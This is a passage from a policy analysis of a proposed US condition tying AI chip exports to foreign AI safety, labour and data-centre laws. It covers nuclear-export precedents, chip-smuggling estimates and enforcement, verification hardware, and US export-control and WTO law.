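Nuclear exports are the closest precedent, because the United States was withholding something that other countries needed to buy. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 tightened the terms by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors, including sites with no American equipment. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements and gave buyers about two years before exports would stop.

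Some close partners, including Australia, Canada and eventually Japan, agreed to give Washington the new veto over what they did with American-supplied fuel. The European Community refused, and presidents extended an exemption for it every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. The probability p that Europe would agree to the veto can't have been high after the first few extensions.

India refused as well. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for the reactors at Tarapur for 30 years, and India saw the new law as a breach of that promise. President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980, and the Senate narrowly rejected an attempt to block them. In 1982 the two countries agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. India never accepted inspection of all its sites. Brazil, facing the same demand, had already turned to West Germany for nuclear technology and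 got reactor fuel from Europe.

Timing explains much of this. In the early 1970s the United States was almost the only Western exporter of enriched uranium. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders, which alarmed its customers, and by the end of the decade European plants were also selling fuel. Congress imposed its strictest condition as the American near-monopoly was ending.

The failures are also easier to see than the successes. In 1976, before the Act, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium, after the United States threatened its reactor programme and its security ties. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that countries which depend on the United States tend to give way before it imposes sanctions. If so, the countries it does sanction are mostly ones that were never likely to give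 way. With chips, too, a dependent country might quietly pass a law, while the public would mainly hear about the countries that refused.

One nuclear deal did lead to roughly the kind of law described in section 4. In 2009 the UAE banned uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing, and its agreement with the United States made the ban binding. The UAE gave up little by doing so, because it had announced the policy the year before, had no enrichment plant to close and wanted to reassure the world about its first reactors. Jordan resisted making the same promise because it wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium.

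In 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed to require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear sites as a condition of new sales, so a country that refused could no longer buy from France instead. They made an exception for India in 2008, by which time it was a much larger market and a useful partner against China.

### Applying the rule to chips

The buyer had the power in every case except the nuclear ones. Mexico had no other market like the United States nearby for its cars, whereas India needed only one other seller of uranium. This is a reason for caution about section 4, which withholds a supply. But the supply of chips in 2026 looks more like that of enriched uranium in 1970 than in 1982, because there is only one serious alternative, and it is slower and in short supply.

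The advantage has to last long enough for a parliament to pass a law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If Japan began a comparable law in January 2027 and took as long, it would finish in the spring of 2030, by which time Huawei plans to be selling the Ascend 980. Section 4 would start with a ban, so for a foreign government p is effectively the chance that the ban will still be in force when its own law is ready. Washington announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, so Japan might reasonably wait before changing its laws.

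Allies have another reason to doubt that the United States would withhold chips. It needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and it would be asking for their help while refusing them chips. Europe's long exemption from the 1978 nuclear law suggests that the United States might exempt allies from the chip conditions too.

The demands that did produce laws were also much simpler. A minister in Oman, or in Abu Dhabi in 2009, could tell the ruler in one sentence what Congress wanted. Section 4's worker limb is too complicated to explain in one sentence, so q would be low even for a willing government.

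South Korea is probably the best prospect for a narrow safety condition. Its companies want to train large models, and it already has an AI law, so a power to block the most dangerous models would be a modest addition. Germany and France are similar, though they would have to act through the EU. Malaysia is harder to predict. It wants to host large data centres, which need more chips than Huawei can spare, but its own government projects could run on Huawei chips. China is the least likely to change a law for chips, since it is already telling its companies to avoid a chip they are allowed to buy.

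The UAE might agree to a specific demand to allow unions on data-centre building sites, even though it bans unions now. Oman accepted unions for a trade agreement, and the UAE has staked much of its economic future on American chips. Under section 4, though, the Emirati government would gain nothing from allowing these unions until it had also met all the other requirements.

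## Enforcing the condition: what existing chip controls show

A government that refuses to change its laws may doubt that the United States can keep chips out of its country. The four-year-old US controls on China give some idea of how well a ban works against one large country and how hard it would be to enforce one against a hundred smaller ones.

### What the controls on China have achieved

China has far less compute than the United States. The research institute Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch estimate of roughly 15% for China, but the methods may differ, so the two figures don't show that China's share fell.

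ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the compute that Chinese companies have bought, made and rented. It measures the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
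| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The first three rows total about 1.8 million, or 9% of the roughly 20 million that leading designers have supplied worldwide. Including rented chips raises China's share to about 14%.

The share is also low because Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed them again in July 2025. But the American controls also limit what China can make for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are slower, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and its manufacturer can't buy the machines that print the densest circuits. Section 4 of the Moratorium Act would add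 little to these limits, because chipmaking machines are not for use in AI data centres.

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Chinese developers are only about six or seven months behind, by the ChinaTalk estimate given earlier, but they say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute. Companies have a reason to exaggerate a shortage if they want subsidies or an excuse for slow progress, but these complaints fit the production figures.

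Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, provides some counter-evidence. It says it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates the work involved with a standard approximation:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

= 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, it learns from. This cuts the computation by a factor of 33, but the total used in training is still about equal to the EU AI Act's threshold. Cunningham finds Meituan's account feasible, though the company hasn't disclosed how long the training took, and LongCat performs below the leading models.

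Slower chips mainly make training take longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. He concludes that controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly don't determine whether they can build a model at all. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues for keeping the controls because three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, an argument compatible with Cunningham's conclusion.

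Most countries that section 4 would bar have no domestic AI chip supplier like Huawei, so a ban would probably hurt each of them more than chip controls have hurt China. A ban would be less useful for preventing dangerous models, because a country that already has tens of thousands of chips could still train a large model.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of the country's compute.

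Epoch based its estimate of chip smuggling to China partly on indictments and news reports, which describe the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted the weaker allegations, then divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks comes to light. For example, if 150,000 of the reported chips reached China and they are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is 600,000. If they are 80%, the total is under 190,000, and if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from this share. Epoch drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central guess of 25%.

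Epoch also multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch borrowed part of the method. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single indictment.

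Trade records offer another way to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Customs offices sometimes record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, but smuggling would also produce this gap.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. In the $160 million smuggling case mentioned earlier, the government had detained two men by December 2025, and the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty. Savov describes the charges in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*.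 Other cases are much smaller. In one, prosecutors charged four people over a few hundred chips (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

The government has charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, accounted for $252 million of that because it had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

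That penalty was twice the value of the goods. If smugglers faced the same penalty and a 25% chance of getting caught, they would lose an average of half the value of each shipment to fines. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the extra revenue would cover the expected fine. Smugglers also risk prison, which may deter them more, but a front company can disappear before paying its fine.

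Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company, is a harder case to judge. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that any went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*.

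Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, its agents visited the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, and the government has announced no charges against it.

By then, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that China calls the accusation groundless, and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion. Ten days before the listing, the Treasury Secretary publicly complained that it hadn't happened. BIS could not rely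 on a cabinet member's complaint to enforce the rules for every country.

### Why more barred countries would be harder to police

American agents needed Singapore's help to inspect Megaspeed. According to Mohan's *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*, Singapore has also brought fraud charges against three companies in the Aperia group, alleging that their officers lied to server makers about who would use the equipment. A government can prosecute lies to a supplier under its own law, but it would have much less reason to help the United States keep servers out of Japan on the grounds that Japan lacks a law on sharing AI wealth.

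Borders within the European Union would be almost impossible to police because goods cross them without customs checks. If France passed the test and a neighbouring member state failed because of its national labour law, a lorry could take servers there from France in an afternoon.

The buyers would also be different. Many people who would refuse to supply China's armed forces might see nothing wrong with selling a server to a Japanese bank. Companies that now report suspicious orders might be less willing to do so, and juries might be less willing to convict.

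### Whose law counts when a company rents chips

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. They don't cross a border, so customs officers never see them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for very large training runs, because of the distance. But MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has cited accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips overseas.

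Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent compute in South-East Asia, according to a person cited in a news agency report carried by CNA. Alibaba disputes the subsidiary's placement on the Entity List and says it has never diverted restricted chips. Renting was generally legal before November 2026, so estimates of rented compute don't measure illegal activity.

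A condition about national laws makes renting more important, because some countries will be able to import chips and others won't. Suppose South Korea passes the test and Ruritania fails because it has no worker law. A Ruritanian company could still rent 5,000 H100s in Seoul and use them to automate its call centres at home, without importing any chips. Section 4 would allow this, because its test covers only the country where the chips are.

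A rule on renting would have to say which country's law counts for each part of the standard. South Korean law determines whether the data centre raises electricity bills or pays union wages. The safety of a model depends more on the law where its developer is based or where people use it. The workers who may lose their jobs are in Ruritania. A drafter could therefore apply the data-centre requirements to the site and the safety and worker requirements to the customer's country.

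Using the headquarters test from the November 2026 rule would stop the Ruritanian company from renting in Seoul, but it would also stop its subsidiary in a country that passed. Cloud companies would also have much more to check. The arms-embargo list covers just over 20 countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A strict version of section 4, by contrast, could bar customers from nearly every country, including most of a European cloud company's clients.

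### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 financial year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. In recent years it has had between 500 and 600 staff and roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad, some covering many countries. In the 2023 financial year, it made about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers of all types of controlled products. CNAS (2025) calls the agency under-resourced and says its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

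Reading foreign laws would be the smaller part of the work. If three specialists, in AI safety, labour and energy, each spent two months on a country, covering 135 countries, the number in the fisheries review, would take 810 months of work, or about 17 people for four years. They would also need translators, lawyers and time for appeals.

Inspecting data centres would take many more. Suppose the approved countries have 2,000 large data centres, and each inspection takes two people 15 working days, including travel and the report. At 220 working days a year:

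2,000 × 2 × 15 ÷ 220 ≈ 273 inspectors

That would cover one visit to each site a year. Visiting a fifth of the sites each year would take about 55 inspectors, still more than four times the number of officers BIS has abroad. Neither figure includes the inspectors needed to search for smuggled chips in countries that failed the test, and those countries' governments would have no reason to let American inspectors in.

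Informants could help enforce the condition. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* describes a proposal to reward people who report export violations and protect them from retaliation. This might work better for labour conditions than for smuggling, since an underpaid electrician knows it and his union has a reason to complain. A drafter could let foreign unions and residents' groups submit evidence directly to the Secretary, which would cost much less than employing hundreds of inspectors.

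### What verification hardware could confirm

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 and would require chipmakers to include location verification in their chips before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

One method is to time a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

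maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip's answer reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. But it could be in Malaysia, Singapore or parts of Indonesia and Thailand. More servers would narrow the area, but Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are about a kilometre apart at their closest, and ordinary network delays are much longer than the time a signal takes to cross that distance. Location checks therefore suit a ban on one distant country better than a rule that treats neighbouring countries differently.

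Other tools could show what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies' billing records already show who rented chips, how many they rented and for how long, which would help officials decide whether a site runs AI "at scale".

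Better hardware would help BIS enforce the ban at the border, but it wouldn't help the Secretary decide which countries to ban. It couldn't detect whether a country enforces its labour law, whether the electrician who installed a chip belonged to a union, whether the town voted for the data centre or whether a regulator has ever refused an unsafe product. Officials would have to get that information from local records and people in the country.

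### When a country repeals the law after delivery

If Malaysia passed the required laws, imported 20,000 chips and then repealed the laws, section 4 would let it keep using the chips (see the first section). The US government could block further exports, but the effect would depend on how fast other buyers were adding chips. The compute in newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a country that has 2% of it and gets no more will have 0.8% after a year and about 0.3% after two. That decline would matter more to a government that wants to train leading models than to one that runs a chatbot for its tax office.

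Delivering the chips in stages would give Washington more influence. If Malaysia were due to receive 5,000 chips a year for four years and repealed the required law after the first delivery, it would lose the other 15,000. But a company might not be able to borrow money for a data centre if filling it depended on parliament leaving the law unchanged.

A drafter could also require operators to get a new authorisation after the repeal to keep using the chips for large-scale AI. The November 2026 rule has a similar requirement for operators that change their customers. A Malaysian company that ignored the requirement could lose access to replacement parts and future exports, and Nvidia already refuses to repair restricted products. But the United States couldn't seize the chips, and Malaysia could forbid its companies to comply.

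Washington has more control where American companies own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five of them own over 70% of the world's AI compute, though much of it is in the United States. Congress could order these companies to stop serving customers in a country that repealed the required laws. A rule that favoured them would be easier to enforce, but it would make other countries more dependent on suppliers that Washington can order to cut them off. Macron objected to this dependence when Anthropic's models went offline in June.

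Governments might eventually enforce the condition through the chips themselves. Ansari describes a chip with a usage allowance that runs down as it works and must be renewed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to install them widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and they would not affect chips sold before then. A buyer would also pay less for a chip that another government could switch off, or agree to fewer new laws to get it.

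Cutting off installed chips could harm people who had no part in the repeal. By then, the 20,000 chips might be running hospital software, and the law might have ended because a court struck it down. The rule could give the country a year to replace the law, during which new deliveries would be suspended but essential services could continue.

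## Checking the condition against US law and trade law

The Commerce Department already restricts chip exports without asking Congress each time, so an administration that supported section 4 might try to impose a similar condition by regulation. Its authority would come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS (2025) cites as the legal basis for its main powers. If the Act doesn't authorize such a condition, Congress would have to pass a new statute, which other governments could challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

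### What Commerce could do under the 2018 Act

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows export controls for two broad reasons. The government may restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security. It may also restrict exports "if necessary to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its declared international obligations. A more detailed list of purposes includes stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, and protecting human rights. The list doesn't mention labour standards or the environment.

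Of the three conditions, AI safety is the most closely connected to the listed harms. If a country lets anyone release a model that can help make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, chips sold there could contribute to those harms. That argument would support a rule about dangerous models, but not one that requires foreign governments to approve low-risk systems such as spam filters.

Commerce could also defend refusing chips to a country that bans unions, because governments widely recognise the freedom to form a union as a human right. Commerce would struggle to show that a country violates human rights by having no project labour agreements, or by leaving AI profits with shareholders.

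The environmental aims are the hardest to justify under US law. Commerce could call climate change a foreign-policy matter, but the United States has left the Paris climate agreement, so Commerce couldn't claim to be carrying out an obligation under it. Showing an American interest in what Malaysian households pay for electricity would be even harder.

The Act also limits how officials use these powers. They must first consider the effect on the American economy and avoid harming the country's technological leadership, which would be difficult if a rule closed most foreign markets for large-scale AI. The Act describes multilateral controls as the most effective and requires the president to seek other governments' cooperation. It states that unilateral controls work less well on goods "widely available from foreign sources". This matters little for an H200 as long as Huawei can't meet its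 orders, but much more for the storage drives and network switches that section 4 also covers, since companies in many countries make them.

Another clause allows the government to use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the Act's statement of policy. Almost no export control could serve all of them, so a court would probably read the clause loosely. But a company challenging a labour condition would certainly quote it.

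Such a company would have trouble getting a court to hear its case, because the Act exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. It could still argue that Commerce had gone beyond the statute altogether. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. A narrow condition about dangerous models or forced labour would have a fair chance of surviving, but the full list in section 4 probably wouldn't.

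### The dispute over remote access

The control on remote access that BIS issued in November 2026 shows how broadly the agency is willing to interpret the Act. The Act gives the president power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, whoever makes them. It also covers support that Americans give, anywhere in the world, to certain activities, such as building missiles or helping foreign intelligence services. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in its own building isn't obviously doing any of this.

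BIS used to hold that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. It advised this in 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer.

The November rule gets around this by treating a change to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chip. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. WilmerHale think it appears to expand the agency's authority and doubt that the Act supports the whole rule, particularly as BIS had asked Congress for a new law on the subject. In the announcement, BIS also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which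 WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a reasonable argument that it can require a new licence when the end use of exported chips changes, because its regulations have long counted a change of end use as a transfer. That argument wouldn't cover a country that repeals its labour law after delivery, because a repeal doesn't change how the chips are used. A drafter who wants a repeal to trigger a new licence requirement should put that requirement in a statute.

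### What Congress could do

Congress has much more freedom than the Commerce Department, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. It could ban exports for purposes that the 2018 Act doesn't mention and ask officials to judge foreign laws. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president end duty-free treatment for countries whose duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable. The word "comparable" in the export condition is about as vague as the standard in that law.

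The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress couldn't soften the ban by replacing it with a surcharge on chips exported to countries that fail the test.

World trade rules wouldn't help a company that sued in an American court. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it specified that American law prevails where the two conflict and that private parties can't sue under the agreements. Nvidia or its German customer would have to persuade a government to bring a case at the WTO.

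### The two rules that section 4 would break

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, bans members from prohibiting or restricting exports to other members, except through duties, taxes or other charges. It has a few exceptions, such as temporary export bans to relieve critical food shortages, but none fits AI chips. Section 4 requires the Secretary to prohibit exports, so it would breach Article XI unless the United States could justify it under one of the treaty's general defences.

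The case is less clear when the chips never enter the United States. A server that goes from Taiwan to Frankfurt is a Taiwanese export, and Article XI was aimed at governments that restrict goods leaving their own territory. The United States might argue that the article doesn't apply to its re-export rules. Germany would reply that the rules have the same effect as a restriction on exports from US territory.

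Under Article I, a member that gives one country an advantage in its export rules must immediately and unconditionally give every other member the same advantage for similar goods. If South Korea passed the section 4 test and could buy H100s while Japan failed and couldn't, Japan would have a strong complaint. If Commerce read the standard so strictly that every country failed, it would be treating them all alike, and only Article XI would be at issue.

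In 1952 a GATT panel ruled on a very similar condition in a dispute over Belgian family allowances. Belgium charged a 7.5% levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies, but exempted goods from countries with family-allowance systems like its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and the panel found that the exemption breached Article I. The exemption made trade terms depend on another country's social legislation, as section 4's worker requirement would.

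### The general exceptions

A measure that breaks these rules can still be lawful under Article XX if it serves one of the aims listed there. Three are relevant here: protecting public morals; protecting human, animal or plant life or health; and conserving exhaustible natural resources. For the first two, the measure must be "necessary". For the third, it need only relate to conservation, but the government must also restrict production or consumption at home. A measure that meets one of these tests must then satisfy the article's opening words, which forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised protectionism.

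The safety requirement could fall under the exception for life and health if the United States showed that foreign AI built with its chips endangered people. A panel would ask how much the ban reduces the danger and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. A complainant could point out that section 4 still lets anyone rent chips in an American data centre, and that a rule limited to dangerous models would restrict far less trade.

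Article XX mentions labour explicitly only in an exception for products of prison labour, which doesn't help here, so the United States would have to rely on the exception for public morals. In 2014 WTO judges accepted that Europeans' moral objection to cruel seal hunting could justify a ban on seal products, though the EU lost because its exceptions for some hunts were unfair. An American refusal to take part in exploiting workers might qualify on the same basis. But the moral objection would look selective as long as existing American data centres could operate without the same protections.

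In a pending case that concerns labour more directly, Brazil is challenging two American duties, one of 12.5% that followed an investigation into alleged forced labour and a separate one of 25%. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

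### Shrimp and turtles

The best guide to the environmental defence and the comparability test is a dispute over shrimp nets that drown sea turtles. American regulations of 1987 required shrimp trawlers to protect turtles, mainly by fitting their nets with a grid and an escape hatch. American fishermen then faced a cost that some foreign competitors didn't. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless the US government certified the country where the boats came from. One way to qualify was to have a programme "comparable" to the American one and a comparable rate of turtle deaths.

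The State Department at first applied the law only to countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. In 1995 an American court ordered the government to apply it worldwide, which left other countries about four months to adapt. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. The first panel found that the ban breached Article XI, according to *US – Shrimp*, the WTO's one-page summary of the case.

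The United States appealed and partly won. In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that turtles are an exhaustible natural resource and that the ban related to conserving them. The ban also met the requirement for matching restrictions at home, because American boats had to protect turtles too. The Appellate Body didn't object in principle to making trade depend on another country's policies, which it considered a common feature of measures under Article XX.

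The ban failed because of the way officials applied it. The law asked for programmes comparable to the US one, but in practice officials demanded essentially the same programme, regardless of local conditions. They refused shrimp from an uncertified country even if the boat that caught it had used the approved device. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but hadn't made a serious effort to negotiate with the four complainants. Countries that applied for certification got no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

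The United States kept the statute and rewrote the guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a different programme if it was comparably effective, and importers could bring in shrimp from uncertified countries if the boat that caught it had used the device. The government also opened negotiations with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised rule in October 2000 and lost. The WTO Appellate Body (2001) held that the new test was flexible enough, and that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but didn't have to reach an agreement before restricting imports.

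| | First shrimp rule | Revised shrimp rule | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a country needs | Essentially the American programme | A programme comparable in effectiveness | "Comparable" statutes or regulations |
| Good conduct in a country that fails | Doesn't help | Allows the sale | Doesn't help |
| Negotiations | Serious with some countries only | Offered to the others | None required |
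| Hearing and written reasons | No | Yes | None required |

Section 4 uses the same word as the shrimp law, so whether it survived a legal challenge would depend heavily on how Commerce applied that word. If the Secretary demanded project labour agreements from Japan, he would repeat the first mistake almost exactly. If he accepted other ways of protecting workers and gave Japan a hearing, he would be closer to the rule that survived. The bill also has no negotiating period and no route for careful buyers in a country that fails the condition. The Secretary couldn't fix these gaps, but a sponsor who reintroduces the bill could.

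Section 4 is also harder to defend for a reason that redrafting wouldn't change. The turtle species in the case migrate and swim in American waters, which the judges treated as a sufficient link with the United States. They left open whether a country can use Article XX to protect something entirely inside another country. Greenhouse gases have an even clearer link to the United States than turtles do, but water use in Johor and electricity bills in Frankfurt have no comparable link.

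### Whether a halt at home helps

The sponsors could argue that the Moratorium Act is fair because it would stop American companies from building AI data centres too. China tried a similar defence after the United States, the EU and Japan complained in 2012 about its limits on exports of tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It said that its export quotas conserved a scarce resource and that it also capped mining and production at home.

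China lost in 2014. The Appellate Body required domestic restrictions that actually worked with the export limits to promote conservation, though they didn't have to burden Chinese and foreign buyers equally. The quotas kept material from foreign buyers and left it available to Chinese manufacturers, and could even encourage consumption in China by making the material cheaper there. The panel thought the quotas served industrial policy more than conservation.

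The moratorium is a much more convincing restriction than China's. American companies couldn't put the withheld chips into new or upgraded AI data centres, so section 4 wouldn't give them cheap supplies for expansion. Another government would therefore find it hard to portray the whole bill as protection for American industry. American cloud companies might still gain some foreign customers who could no longer import chips.

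The halt helps only with the conservation defence, though. If Ruritania adopted a strict climate law for data centres but still couldn't buy chips because it had no law on job displacement, the United States couldn't claim that the refusal relates to the climate. Giving the environmental condition its own section and export consequences would make the conservation defence much stronger.

The defence also has to hold for as long as the export ban is in force. Once Congress ended the moratorium, the new data-centre laws would become the domestic restriction. If a later Congress weakened those laws but kept the export ban, the United States would be in much the same position as China.

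### The security exception

Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern arms or other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

For decades governments argued over whether anyone else could review such a claim. A WTO panel first ruled on the point in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel decided for itself that there was an emergency and ruled for Russia. It let Russia judge which measures were necessary, as long as Russia acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly connected to its security. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more clearly a government has to explain which security interest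 is at stake.

In 2020 another panel accepted Saudi Arabia's security defence for most of the measures in a dispute with Qatar, but not for its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because worldwide overcapacity in those metals wasn't a grave enough emergency. Another panel that month ruled against a US labelling requirement for goods from Hong Kong.

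Under these rulings, the United States could make a serious case for keeping chips from China's armed forces, but it would have much more trouble defending section 4. To refuse chips to Germany, it would have to explain how the lack of a union-jobs rule at German data centres threatens American security, and the bill's findings don't connect the two.

The American government holds that no WTO panel may judge whether a country has properly used the security exception. It reads the words "which it considers" as leaving the whole question to the country that invokes the exception. PC Gamer reported that when China complained about the chip controls in December 2022, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR) told Reuters that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security. A USTR letter in the same case expressly reserved the American position on this point.

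China's complaint relied on Articles I and XI, which section 4 would breach, and on rules covering services, investment and intellectual property. Kanth (2022) reports in *Trade* that China mainly argued that the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far. USTR's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still gives its status as pending and lists no panel. The last entries date from February 2023, when the United States answered requests from Russia and Taiwan to join the talks. So no WTO panel has ruled on whether chip controls qualify for the security exception.

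### What a government could do if it won

If Japan won a case against section 4, the United States could appeal, and the case would stop. The Appellate Body hasn't been able to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. The WTO can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and without an adopted report it can't authorise Japan to retaliate. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, described such a case as going "into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The steel rulings stalled this way after the United States appealed them.

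The appeals body is unlikely to return soon. In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again. The United States accuses the judges of inventing obligations that members never accepted. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) argues that the limits on the judges' role protect the United States from rules that Congress hasn't approved. China, Brazil, the EU and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined.

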